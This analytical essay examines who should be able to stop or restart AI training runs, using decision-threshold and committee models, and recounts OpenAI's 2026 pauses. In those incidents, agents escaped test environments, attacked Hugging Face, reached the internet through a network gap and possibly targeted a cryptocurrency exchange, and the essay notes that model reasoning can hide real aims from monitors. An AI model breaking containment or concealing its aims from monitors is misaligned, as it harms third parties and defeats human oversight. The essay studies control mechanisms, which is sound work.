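| Monday, 10 a.m. | The training team traces 40 connections to a routine software update. A supplier promises logs on the other three by noon on Tuesday. The chief executive wants to resume at once. |
| Monday, 4 p.m. | The committee is due to meet. |
| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | The 24 hours end. |
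| Tuesday, noon | The supplier's logs arrive. |

If a restart requires the engineer's consent, the chief executive has to ask for it, and the engineer can point to the note from 2 a.m. The run stays off until the logs arrive. The committee's deadline makes no difference, because a restart would still require the engineer's consent if the committee did nothing. If the engineer started demanding a larger monitoring team instead, comparing that with the original note would show that the demand had changed.

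If the chief executive may override the stop, the run restarts at 10 a.m. on Monday, six hours before the committee meets to discuss the stop. The chief executive may be right, since 40 of the 43 connections were harmless. But they will be on record as having resumed the run knowing that the other three were unexplained and that an answer was a day away.

If the stop expires unless the committee renews it, the chief executive cannot resume on Monday. The committee could meet at 4 p.m., extend the stop by a day, and lift it early if the logs are reassuring. But if too few members attend for a valid vote, the run restarts at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. The chief executive could make this more likely by telling the training team to withhold its analysis until late evening, so that members put off the meeting. A record of when the committee asked for the analysis and when it arrived would expose the tactic.

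If an outside body must agree to the restart, the company sends it the full file at noon on Tuesday. If the body takes three days, which would be faster than many of the ethics reviews described earlier, the run restarts at noon on Friday at the earliest.

The next table shows the downsides of each rule if the logs revealed a real gap in the test environment, and if they showed that all the connections were harmless.

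| Restart rule | Earliest restart | Hours run with the gap open, if there was one | Hours lost, if there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer must agree | Tuesday, noon | 0 | 34 |
| The chief executive may override | Monday, 10 a.m. | 26 | 8 |
| The stop expires, and the committee extends it | Tuesday, noon | 0 | 34 |
| The stop expires, and the committee does not vote | Tuesday, 2 a.m. | 10 | 24 |
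| An outside body must agree | Friday, noon | 0 | 106 |

An outside review adds three days in this case but prevents no more exposure than the engineer's consent or the committee's extension. It would be more useful after the logs had confirmed a gap, when the chief executive might be too ready to believe that the engineers had closed it. The company could leave the first few days to its committee and require outside agreement only after a confirmed breach, much as nuclear regulation reserves the NRC's authorisation for breaches of safety limits.

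The company could also keep the run paused until the committee has voted, so that a missed meeting no longer restarts it. The chief executive would then have a reason to get the committee its evidence quickly. But a committee member who opposes the run could prolong the pause by staying away from the meeting, so the company would need substitute members and an attendance record.

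## What each kind of mistake costs, and which approval rule follows

Supporters of easy stops generally think that a wrongful approval does far more harm than a wrongful stop. Defenders of a single decision-maker tend to see a smaller difference, partly because a company can fall behind its competitors during a long stop. A few simple models show how much the choice of rule depends on the ratio between the two harms, and what else it depends on.

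### The chance of danger that justifies a stop

Suppose one person has to decide whether a project goes ahead. Let P be the chance that the project is dangerous, L the loss from approving a dangerous project, and D the loss from stopping a safe one. The average loss is P × L from going ahead and (1 − P) × D from stopping, so stopping has the smaller average loss whenever P is greater than D/(D + L).

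If a wrongful approval and a wrongful stop are equally bad, the decision-maker should stop only when danger is more likely than not. If a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad, they should stop once the chance of danger passes 1/101, or about 1%. People can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the decision. In the invented Thursday release, the safety officer and the chief executive might both put the chance of danger at 3%. If the officer thinks a wrongful approval would be 100 times as bad as a wrongful stop, they should want to stop. The chief executive should want to go ahead if they think it would be 20 times as bad, because their threshold is then just under 5%.

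The formula allows only two options, but a developer can usually wait and run more tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can treat, test first or withhold treatment. Testing is the best choice when the probability of disease lies between them. Suppose that L is 100 times D, and that the loss from a short stop for a conclusive test is a tenth of D. The developer should then run the test whenever the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 90%. A brief stop is worthwhile at a tenth of the probability that would justify cancelling the project, which supports the intermediate view. Few safety tests are conclusive, however, and a weaker test would narrow the range.

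Where researchers can estimate the harm from each kind of mistake, the best approval threshold varies widely between cases. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data on the burden of disease to weigh approving ineffective drugs against rejecting effective ones. The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. For deadly diseases without existing treatments, such as pancreatic cancer, they estimated the best figure at 27.9%, because those patients lose so much when a regulator rejects a drug that works. For prostate cancer, they found 2.5% too lenient. An AI developer that applied one standard to every decision would probably also be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

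### One approval or two

A company can also choose how many people must approve. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one reviewer's approval is enough, so another reviewer can still approve a project that one has rejected.

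Suppose 5% of a developer's projects are unsafe. Two reviewers judge each project independently, and each approves 90% of the safe projects and 20% of the unsafe ones.

| Rule | Safe projects that pass | Unsafe projects that pass | Average cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% | 0.095D + 0.010L |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% | 0.1805D + 0.002L |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% | 0.0095D + 0.018L |

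If both reviewers must approve, for example, the company wrongly stops 19% of its safe projects. Safe projects make up 95% of the total, so it wrongly stops 0.95 × 0.19 = 18.05% of all projects. Compared with letting either reviewer approve, requiring both raises the expected loss from wrongful stops by 0.171D and lowers the expected loss from wrongful approvals by 0.016L. Requiring both therefore has the lower total expected loss when L/D exceeds 0.171/0.016, or about 10.7.

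As Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explain in a draft of the article, the two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. In the example, the reviewers disagree about 18% of safe projects and 32% of unsafe ones. Because safe projects are much more common, only 8.6% of the disputed projects are unsafe. The company should stop a disputed project if D/(D + L) is below 8.6%, which again means L/D is above about 10.7.

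The single reviewer's costs fall exactly halfway between those of the other two rules, so in this model having one person decide alone is never the lowest-cost arrangement. The company should require both approvals if wrongful approvals are costly enough, and otherwise let either person approve. The case for a single decision-maker has to rest on things the model leaves out, such as speed, accountability and the cost of a second review.

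The arithmetic also applies to work already under way. Sah and Stiglitz show that letting projects proceed unless one reviewer vetoes them is equivalent to requiring both approvals, if coordination takes no resources. An "any can stop" rule for a training run is therefore as strict as "all must approve", but only if everyone who can stop it is paying attention. Suppose each reviewer checks half the cases and lets the rest continue by default. Each then lets 60% of unsafe work continue, and 36% gets past both, the same share as if both checked every case but either could approve it alone.

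Further approvals soon become expensive:

| Required approvals | Safe projects blocked | Unsafe projects that pass | L/D above which the last approval is worth requiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 19% | 4% | 10.7 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.8% | 48 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.16% | 216 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 974 |

If the company requires five approvals, it blocks about 41% of its safe projects. The fifth approval is worth requiring only if a wrongful approval does nearly a thousand times as much harm as a wrongful stop.

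A developer could instead ask three people and require two of them to approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extended their analysis to committees and worked out the best size and level of consensus. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), later research found that intermediate structures can balance the two errors in ways that neither extreme can, but they require consulting more people. In the example, a two-out-of-three rule passes 97% of safe projects and 10% of unsafe ones. Its expected loss is lower than that of requiring both of two reviewers to approve, as long as L/D is below 48.

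These figures apply only if reviewers report whether they think a project is safe. If each reviewer has already allowed for how bad a disaster would be, requiring both approvals counts that twice. Suppose two stricter reviewers, about as good at telling safe projects from unsafe ones, each approve 60% of safe projects and 3% of unsafe ones. Requiring both approvals would block 64% of safe projects and would be worthwhile only if L/D exceeded about 157, so even if L were 100 times D, the company would do better to let either reviewer approve. The company should therefore tell its reviewers whether to judge only the danger or to weigh the consequences as well.

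### When one person can act alone

If several people can each act without the others' consent, the most optimistic of them decides whether the action happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action's harm equals one standard deviation of that error (roughly the typical size of an error). One person alone would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, at least one would do so about 50% of the time.

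The problem in the model comes only from the number of people who can act. None of them is selfish or unusually optimistic. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not, but their restraint made no difference once his rabbits began to breed.

Letting any one person stop a project produces the opposite bias. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as formally the same problem with the sign reversed. If a project is beneficial by one standard deviation and four people can each block it, at least one of them will wrongly block it about half the time. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

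The two kinds of mistake are equally likely, but the harm they do can differ greatly, because colleagues can usually lift a wrongful stop. The harm from wrongful stops therefore depends on how long they last. Suppose 200 engineers can each halt a training run, and each does so wrongly once in a thousand days. Together they will wrongly halt it about once every five days of training. If each stop lasts an hour, the run loses less than 1% of its time, but if each lasts two weeks, it loses nearly three-quarters. A company can therefore safely let hundreds of people order an hour-long stop, but not a two-week one.

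Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, hold a majority vote or let one person decide for the group. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the group's bias, though the group would still be exposed to that member's errors. If none of this is possible, anyone about to act alone should demand stronger evidence, because they are probably the outlier. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if the benefit appears to exceed one standard deviation.

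By the same reasoning, a safety officer about to order a stop should ask why nobody else has ordered one. If several colleagues have studied the same test result and are content to continue, the officer may well be wrong. But colleagues' inaction is weak evidence against stopping if they have not seen the result or are afraid of the chief executive.

The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the paper's call for conformity, because much scientific and political progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. The paper partly concedes this, but replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures against acting alone were once much stronger. The objection is more convincing for actions that others can reverse than for publishing a dangerous model.

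### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A second approval adds less protection if both reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose that on half of all projects, safe or unsafe, the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict. Requiring both approvals then lets through 12% of unsafe projects instead of 4%. The break-even ratio remains 10.7 because disagreements become half as common among both safe and unsafe projects. But the company gains less by choosing the better rule.

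The break-even ratio does change if the reviewers share only their mistakes about unsafe projects, which could happen if a dangerous model behaved well whenever anyone tested it. If the reviewers automatically agreed on half of the unsafe projects but judged every safe one independently, the second approval would be worth requiring only when L/D exceeded about 21.

A larger committee does not necessarily help. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a panel whose members' biases have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean that they all lean the same way. Twelve such reviewers reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging their scores still cancels much of the random variation, so the panel becomes more confident but stays almost as biased as one member.

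Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how far AI reviewers share their errors. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks with known answers, such as checking computer programs and mathematical solutions. A model asked the same question again usually made the same errors, with a median correlation of 1.00. Errors by models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. A developer that used several copies of one model as reviewers would therefore get little more protection than from one copy.

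The same experiment compared ways of setting the number of required approvals. Choosing the number based on the relative harm of the two errors reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also allowing for shared errors brought the reduction to about 16%. Human safety staff may share more or fewer errors than language models do. But the results suggest that a company should assess the relative harm of the two errors before modeling its reviewers' shared errors in detail.

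It should also try to give its reviewers different evidence. A second person who runs separate tests, or an outside evaluator with access to the model, will probably catch more than another signatory who reads the same report.

### Reviewers who adjust to the rule

Sah and Stiglitz give some theoretical support to the earlier worry that shared approval makes people less careful. When reviewers in their model choose their own standards, they are more lenient if all of them must approve a project than if one approval is enough. If each of two reviewers relaxed until they approved 95% of safe projects and 45% of unsafe ones, together they would pass about 90% of the safe projects and 20% of the unsafe ones, which is no better than one careful reviewer.

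Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, identify a further problem with requiring juries to be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. A doubtful juror may reason that, in that case, the others must have found the evidence convincing, and so vote to convict too. If jurors vote strategically in this way, unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals. Larger juries may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

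Approving a project here is like convicting a defendant, since both require everyone to agree. Suppose five reviewers must all approve, L is 100 times D, and one reviewer has a worrying test result. That reviewer's refusal changes the outcome only if the other four approve. If those four have judged honestly, the chance that the project is unsafe is only about 0.1%, even with the worrying result. This is below the 1% threshold, so the doubtful reviewer has a good reason to approve. But if all five reason this way, each is relying on judgements that the others have not really made.

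If one reviewer has doubts, the chance of danger is 8.6% with two reviewers and 2% with three, so the doubtful reviewer should still refuse. The temptation to go along with the others begins when there are four reviewers. In the table above, the fourth approval is also the first that is not worth requiring when L is 100 times D, so a company that doesn't require too many approvals avoids much of this problem.

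*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* replies that unanimity performs much better when jurors can talk before they vote and a deadlock leads to a new trial. A safety committee can easily meet both conditions, because its members can discuss the worrying result and a refusal can lead to another test instead of ending the project.

### Four decisions about a model

For a training run, the length of the stop matters most. Suppose the loss from a three-month halt would be a hundredth of the harm it might prevent, and that the loss grows evenly with time. The loss from a one-day stop would then be about one nine-thousandth of the harm, so even a 0.01% chance of preventing the harm would almost be enough to justify it. The loss may be smaller still if the company shifts resources to safety work during the stop, as Heath reported of OpenAI. Brief stops should therefore be easy to order, even if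 long ones are not.

The cost of a stop is hardest to estimate when nobody knows how long it will last. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An open-ended condition like this may be sensible, but it prevents whoever orders the stop from knowing D in advance.

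Stopping a training run also doesn't stop models already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of advancing to a more capable model from the danger of operating an existing one, which accumulates for as long as the model runs. An engineer worried about agents that staff are already using needs the power to stop those agents.

For an internal deployment, L depends heavily on what the model can access. A model that can change the company's code and use its computers could do far more damage than one in an isolated environment. Wide access probably warrants two approvals, while one may be enough for a small trial. But both reviewers are likely to rely on the same alignment tests, and a model that recognised those tests could deceive them both. The second reviewer might do better to study records of the model's behaviour in a limited trial instead.

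An ordinary release through the company's servers has a lower L/D than publishing the weights, because the company can withdraw the model. For a minor update, the ratio could easily be below 10.7, and then either the officer or the chief executive should be able to approve it alone. If the new model is much better at breaking into computer systems, the ratio might be 20 or more, and a two-out-of-three vote would be reasonable. The ratio can fall below one if the model already on sale is more dangerous than its replacement.

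The case for requiring several approvals is strongest for publishing a model's weights, because publication is irreversible. If L is 100 times D, the example supports requiring three approvals.

The unilateralist's curse also applies between companies. Suppose five developers have similarly dangerous models, and at each company one person decides whether to publish, with a 20% chance of wrongly approving. The chance that at least one company publishes is 67%. If one company requires two independent approvals, this falls only to 61%, but if all five do, it falls to about 18%. This is a reasonable argument for common rules. Once one developer has published, the others can also use marginal risk analysis to justify publishing.

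### The numbers nobody has measured

Under the model, either of two people should be able to approve if L is five times D, but three approvals should be required if L is 100 times D. People who disagree about the ratio can therefore use the model correctly and choose different rules. Nobody has measured L or D for any of these four decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened.

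Estimates of P also vary widely and tend to cover years of development rather than one decision. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a 75% chance of catastrophe but treats this as the top of a range and repeats its calculations with 25%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15% and cautions that the studies behind this figure face significant uncertainty.

These totals shouldn't be compared directly with a 1% threshold, because the threshold applies to each decision separately. If a 75% risk came evenly from a thousand separate decisions, each would carry a risk of only about 0.14%, and a decision-maker who stopped work only above 1% would approve all of them. For a catastrophe on that scale, L must be far more than 100 times the loss from stopping any single project, so the threshold for each decision should be much lower. A company should also track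 the total risk from its approvals.

How much a stop reduces the danger is just as uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the paper's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 8% if safety research comes first and 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI services over five years. On those figures, the delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe would destroy more than about a fifth of that five-year value, as a permanent loss of human control surely would. But if the research turned out to be useless, the delay would bring no such benefit.

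A developer could at least measure its own reviewers' error rates. Ordinary work reveals little about them, because nobody finds out whether a blocked project was safe. Li and Hai avoided this problem by using cases with known answers, including mathematical solutions in which they had planted an error. A company could slip safety cases with known flaws into its reviewers' workload, and record how often each person approves one and how often two people miss the same flaw. It would learn only about the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to plant, and the safety officer and the chief executive could still disagree about L/D.

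## How stop orders worked at OpenAI in 2026

A company can have a sensible rule about who may stop its work and still stop too late. OpenAI is the best-documented recent case. It halted parts of its research several times between July and October 2026 and published some of the timings. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI's own accounts, which outsiders can only partly check.

### The pauses in July and August

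The first stop came after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents, an internal service that the agents had been using as a message board failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day. But the company did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, when it moved to shut it down, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Hundreds of agents had taken part in the attack.

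OpenAI's staff presumably had the authority to stop these agents during the fifteen days in between, but they did not yet know that the agents were attacking another company. Similarly, the engineers who noticed unauthorised traffic in May did not understand what it meant. OpenAI later explained that it had closely monitored only its riskiest work (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini's magazine that closely monitoring agents' logs was basic.

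Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly. It then reviewed the paused work case by case, which let safer projects restart without waiting for the riskiest. This also meant that many restart approvals replaced a single one, and OpenAI did not name the people who gave them. Their identity matters because a researcher judging their own experiment would be a much weaker check than a security engineer judging someone else's.

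The second stop, which Kahn dates to late July, was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff at a security conference in early August described slowing testing as well, while the company upgraded its security.

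OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Strictly, this was a withheld approval rather than a stop order, because the run had not begun. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do. This standard is demanding, but outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had met it.

According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pauses, as did other research and work on products for customers. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting for more secure systems on 18 August.

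OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August it determined that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability, which gave it a second reason for caution.

These pauses suggest that OpenAI will accept weeks of delay when its leaders are worried. They are poor evidence of whether it can stop something quickly, because the leaders had time to deliberate and none of the planned pauses had to take effect within minutes.

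### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

The rule that OpenAI announced on 18 August was meant for faster-moving problems. Automated monitors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams should either show conclusively that the alarm is false or pause the activity within a further 30 minutes, as described earlier. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause, even if everyone meets their deadlines.

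In the second half-hour, whoever wants to continue has the burden of proof. An engineer who wants a pause only has to point out that nobody has yet explained the alert. A researcher who says the alert is "probably nothing" has not met that burden, even if they are right nine times out of ten.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's monitors raise 100 such alerts, 90 of them false. Within half an hour, staff can clear 60 of the false alarms and confirm four of the ten real violations. They never mistake a real violation for a false alarm.

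| Rule | Real violations that continue | False alarms that cause a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause unless staff show the alert is false | 0 | 30 |
| Continue unless staff show the alert is real | 6 | 0 |

In this example, OpenAI's rule causes 30 needless pauses and prevents six violations from continuing. It is the better rule if letting a violation continue does more than five times as much harm as a needless pause. Most needless pauses should last only until someone explains the alert, so that condition seems easy to meet.

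The rule also gives fairly junior people a reason to act without first persuading the chief executive. OpenAI does not mention any need for senior consent to a pause. But it does not say which of the three teams should carry out the pause, and each might wait for another. Nor does it say what happens if the safety and research teams disagree about an alert. Read literally, the rule should lead to a pause in that case, because the teams have not conclusively shown the alert to be false.

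None of this helps if no alert arrives. The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Forlini notes research, including some by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. Pachocki replied that OpenAI knew of the problem and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. The research model mainly responsible for the July attack was about the same size as Sol, so the new requirement would probably have covered it.

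### Two and a half hours on 20 September

A real incident tested the arrangement about a month later, on a Sunday. An agent in training was working on a search task without permission to access the internet, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The system had worked well up to then, especially compared with July. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown that should have ended the run did not happen. The run continued for about two and a half more hours before someone stopped it by hand.

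If the August rule applied, the teams should have paused the run within 30 minutes of the alert, or about 45 minutes after the agent first reached the internet. They paused it roughly two hours after that deadline. The rule covers only likely violations of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI may have given this alert a lower priority. But a model reaching the internet from a closed training environment seems to be the kind of violation the rule should cover.

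The published accounts do not divide the two and a half hours into time spent deciding and time spent carrying out the decision. The automatic shutdown may have contributed to the delay, because people who wrongly trust a fallback can be slower to stop a run than people who know they must stop it themselves. Someone who believes that a run stops by itself after such an alert has a reason to start investigating at once, and may not check for some time whether the run is still going.

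A few questions to a chatbot probably did little harm, but the same delay could matter much more with other agents. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action a minute, they would take 1.5 million actions in two and a half hours.

The 15-minute figure also describes only an incident the monitors caught. Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn reports that OpenAI had not replied to questions about this. If Transluce is right, the monitors may have missed a more serious incident on the same weekend, or OpenAI may have known about it and not yet disclosed it.

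### The pause until 1 October

OpenAI then went beyond stopping the single run and paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot reports that the pause also covered running those models with tools. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparedness work on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until the company had hardened its systems further. Inference means running a model to produce output.

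Carroll, a senior member of the safety staff, spoke publicly for the pause in a post, but the post does not show that Carroll had ordered the pause or could have prolonged it.

OpenAI set two specific conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to carry out more red-teaming, in which testers try to break through the defences. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, so the emergency stop became permanent for that model. It planned to start a new run with improved alignment training instead.

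OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the conditions for restarting, whereas a nuclear plant that exceeds a safety limit has to wait for its regulator's approval. The accounts of the pause do not name the person who approved the restart, but under the Preparedness Framework it was presumably the chief executive or a designee.

It would also be useful to know who approved the earlier restarts. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that no single compromise would give unauthorised internet access. A month later, a model reached the internet through what the company called a gap in its controls over network restrictions. OpenAI responded by blocking this kind of access at two independent layers. Kahn concludes that the earlier improvements, made after the Hugging Face attack, were insufficient. The published accounts do not establish whether the September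 run was among the work that OpenAI had paused and then allowed to resume, but if it was, that restart was a wrongful approval.

### Requirements before a run and between stages

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published its proposal to require safety documentation for reinforcement learning runs. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved. The company called full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework to turn these practices into firm rules.

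Requiring a documented safety argument applies the logic of the 30-minute rule earlier. Staff would have to show that a run was safe enough before it continued, while no agent was loose and nobody was under time pressure. The requirement amounts to a veto only if someone can reject the document. If the team that wants the run also judges its own argument, the requirement mainly produces a record.

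By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release. The reviews examine both the model and the safeguards around it. 日本時事新聞 describes how the company relies on different protections at each stage:

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
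| Internal deployment | Ordinary work by staff, outside the isolated environment | The model's alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers | The model's alignment, automated filters and investigations after the fact |

The move from the first stage to the second is the larger change for anyone who may need to stop the model, because a model in staff use can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing systems. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment before it leaves isolation. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Before a release, staff also review the alerts the model set off during internal use, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

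Under these reviews, the default is to wait, so a cautious reviewer needs the authority to withhold approval more than a way to stop work quickly. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, but its formal role is only to advise.

Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and if people disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides. When OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule, it set out no such procedure for disagreements about whether an alert was false.

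### A central system for stopping models

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, its central system for halting research models within 35 seconds of a decision. Because the stop happens centrally, it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Stopping a model's output also interrupts reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from the results. The system covers evaluations and data processing too. It would presumably do less to stop pre-training, which uses existing data. OpenAI built the system for research, not for the models customers use.

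If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops, much as a train brakes when its driver lets go of a dead man's handle. The drawback is that a fault in one central system could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. These wrongful stops would probably be short, and an engineer repairing the fault would not have to worry about what unsupervised models were doing in the meantime.

OpenAI also now stops a run automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to decide whether the event is serious enough to stop the run. However, the company had expected a similar stop on 20 September, so staff still need to check that the run has ended and be ready to end it themselves.

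By then OpenAI had also widened its monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the monitoring covered all internal uses of models with tools and most other uses inside and outside the company.

### Who gave the orders

The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene, so the figure measures how fast OpenAI can carry out a stop. It would be the same whether only the chief executive or any engineer could order one. 日本時事新聞 describes the system in some detail but does not say who may give the order.

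The distinction matters for judging whether Control Room would have solved the problem on 20 September. If the person who reviewed the alert decided within a minute to stop the run and then spent two and a half hours looking for a way to do it, Control Room would have allowed them to end the run about 20 minutes after the agent reached the internet. If the reviewer instead spent that time waiting for permission or assuming that the run had already stopped, the new system would have saved very little time.

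Published accounts identify very few of the people behind OpenAI's stops. In the table, "not named" means that the accounts give neither a name nor a position.

| What OpenAI stopped or held back | Who could order it | Who did | Who approved resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that could run code or reach the internet, July | The chief executive or a designee; anyone else not named | Not named | Not named, though OpenAI reviewed each piece of work separately |
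| Two weeks of reinforcement learning, from late July | The chief executive or a designee; anyone else not named | Not named | Not named |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The chief executive or a designee, by withholding approval | Not named | Nobody by 18 August, when the run was still on hold |
| The run that reached the internet, 20 September | The safety, security and research teams, if the 30-minute rule applied | An unnamed person, by hand | Nobody, because OpenAI planned a new run instead |
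| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | The chief executive or a designee; anyone else not named | Not named | Not named, though OpenAI published two conditions |

The entries for the chief executive are inferences from the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's security staff may well have started some of these pauses themselves. The difference matters because a stop that a security engineer orders and the chief executive later endorses is good evidence that the company has spread the power to stop work widely, while a stop ordered by the chief executive shows only that the chief executive was worried.

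The September run is the only entry for which OpenAI had said beforehand that people below the leadership had the power to stop, and it is also the one in which the stop came late. This suggests that giving staff the authority to stop is not enough. It does not support taking that authority away, since asking the chief executive would have added a step, and on 20 September the first 18 minutes went well without that step.

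### What the stops cost

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, though the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. The estimate covers only the computing that OpenAI monitors, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the company's total computing use.

The monitoring overhead is continuous, and it may be a greater burden than the pauses. Over a year, a 20% overhead uses as much computing power as 73 days of the monitored work. The two-week pause and the September pause together lasted about 25 days, and each affected only part of OpenAI's research. The comparison is rough, because buying more processors can offset the monitoring overhead but not the time lost to rivals during a pause. OpenAI gave no figure for how far the September pause set it back against competitors.

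The company has not given a total for its other expenses either. Experts who spoke to Forlini's magazine estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The total would also include whatever OpenAI had already spent on the cancelled September run.

Some of these costs are due more to the security failures than to the power to stop. OpenAI would have needed to investigate the July attack and rebuild its test environments even if only the chief executive could have halted anything. Monitoring is a cost of the power to stop, because nobody can use that power in time without learning of the problem. A fair estimate of the cost of easy stops would also need to include how often staff paused a run over a false alert and how long each pause lasted.

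## Whether people with the power to stop use it against their superiors

OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets fairly junior staff pause a model, but they still work for the managers who wanted it to keep running. People may not use a formal power to stop if they depend on the person they would have to stop. Defenders can reply that such a power may work even if nobody uses it, because a chief executive who expects a refusal will fix the problem before asking for approval.

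### What makes a safety officer dependent

An officer's independence depends mainly on who appoints them, who can remove them, how the company pays them, and whether they can reach the board without the chief executive's permission.

A chief executive who appoints the safety officer can choose someone who tends to agree, and then never has to threaten them. The power to remove the officer can make refusing riskier for them. In the invented Thursday release, the officer put the chance of danger at 3%, above the 1% threshold for stopping that applies when a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful stop. Suppose the officer expects to lose their job if the alarm proves false, and considers that nine times as bad as the wrongful stop itself. A needless stop then counts for 10 instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9%. The officer therefore approves the release, although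 the evidence and the danger to the public haven't changed.

Pay can have a similar effect. An officer with $20 million in company shares loses $400,000 if a halt lowers the share price by 2%. Shares also give the officer a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, especially if the officer cannot sell them for years. But the officer cannot lose more than the shares are worth, however many people outside the company a disaster hurts.

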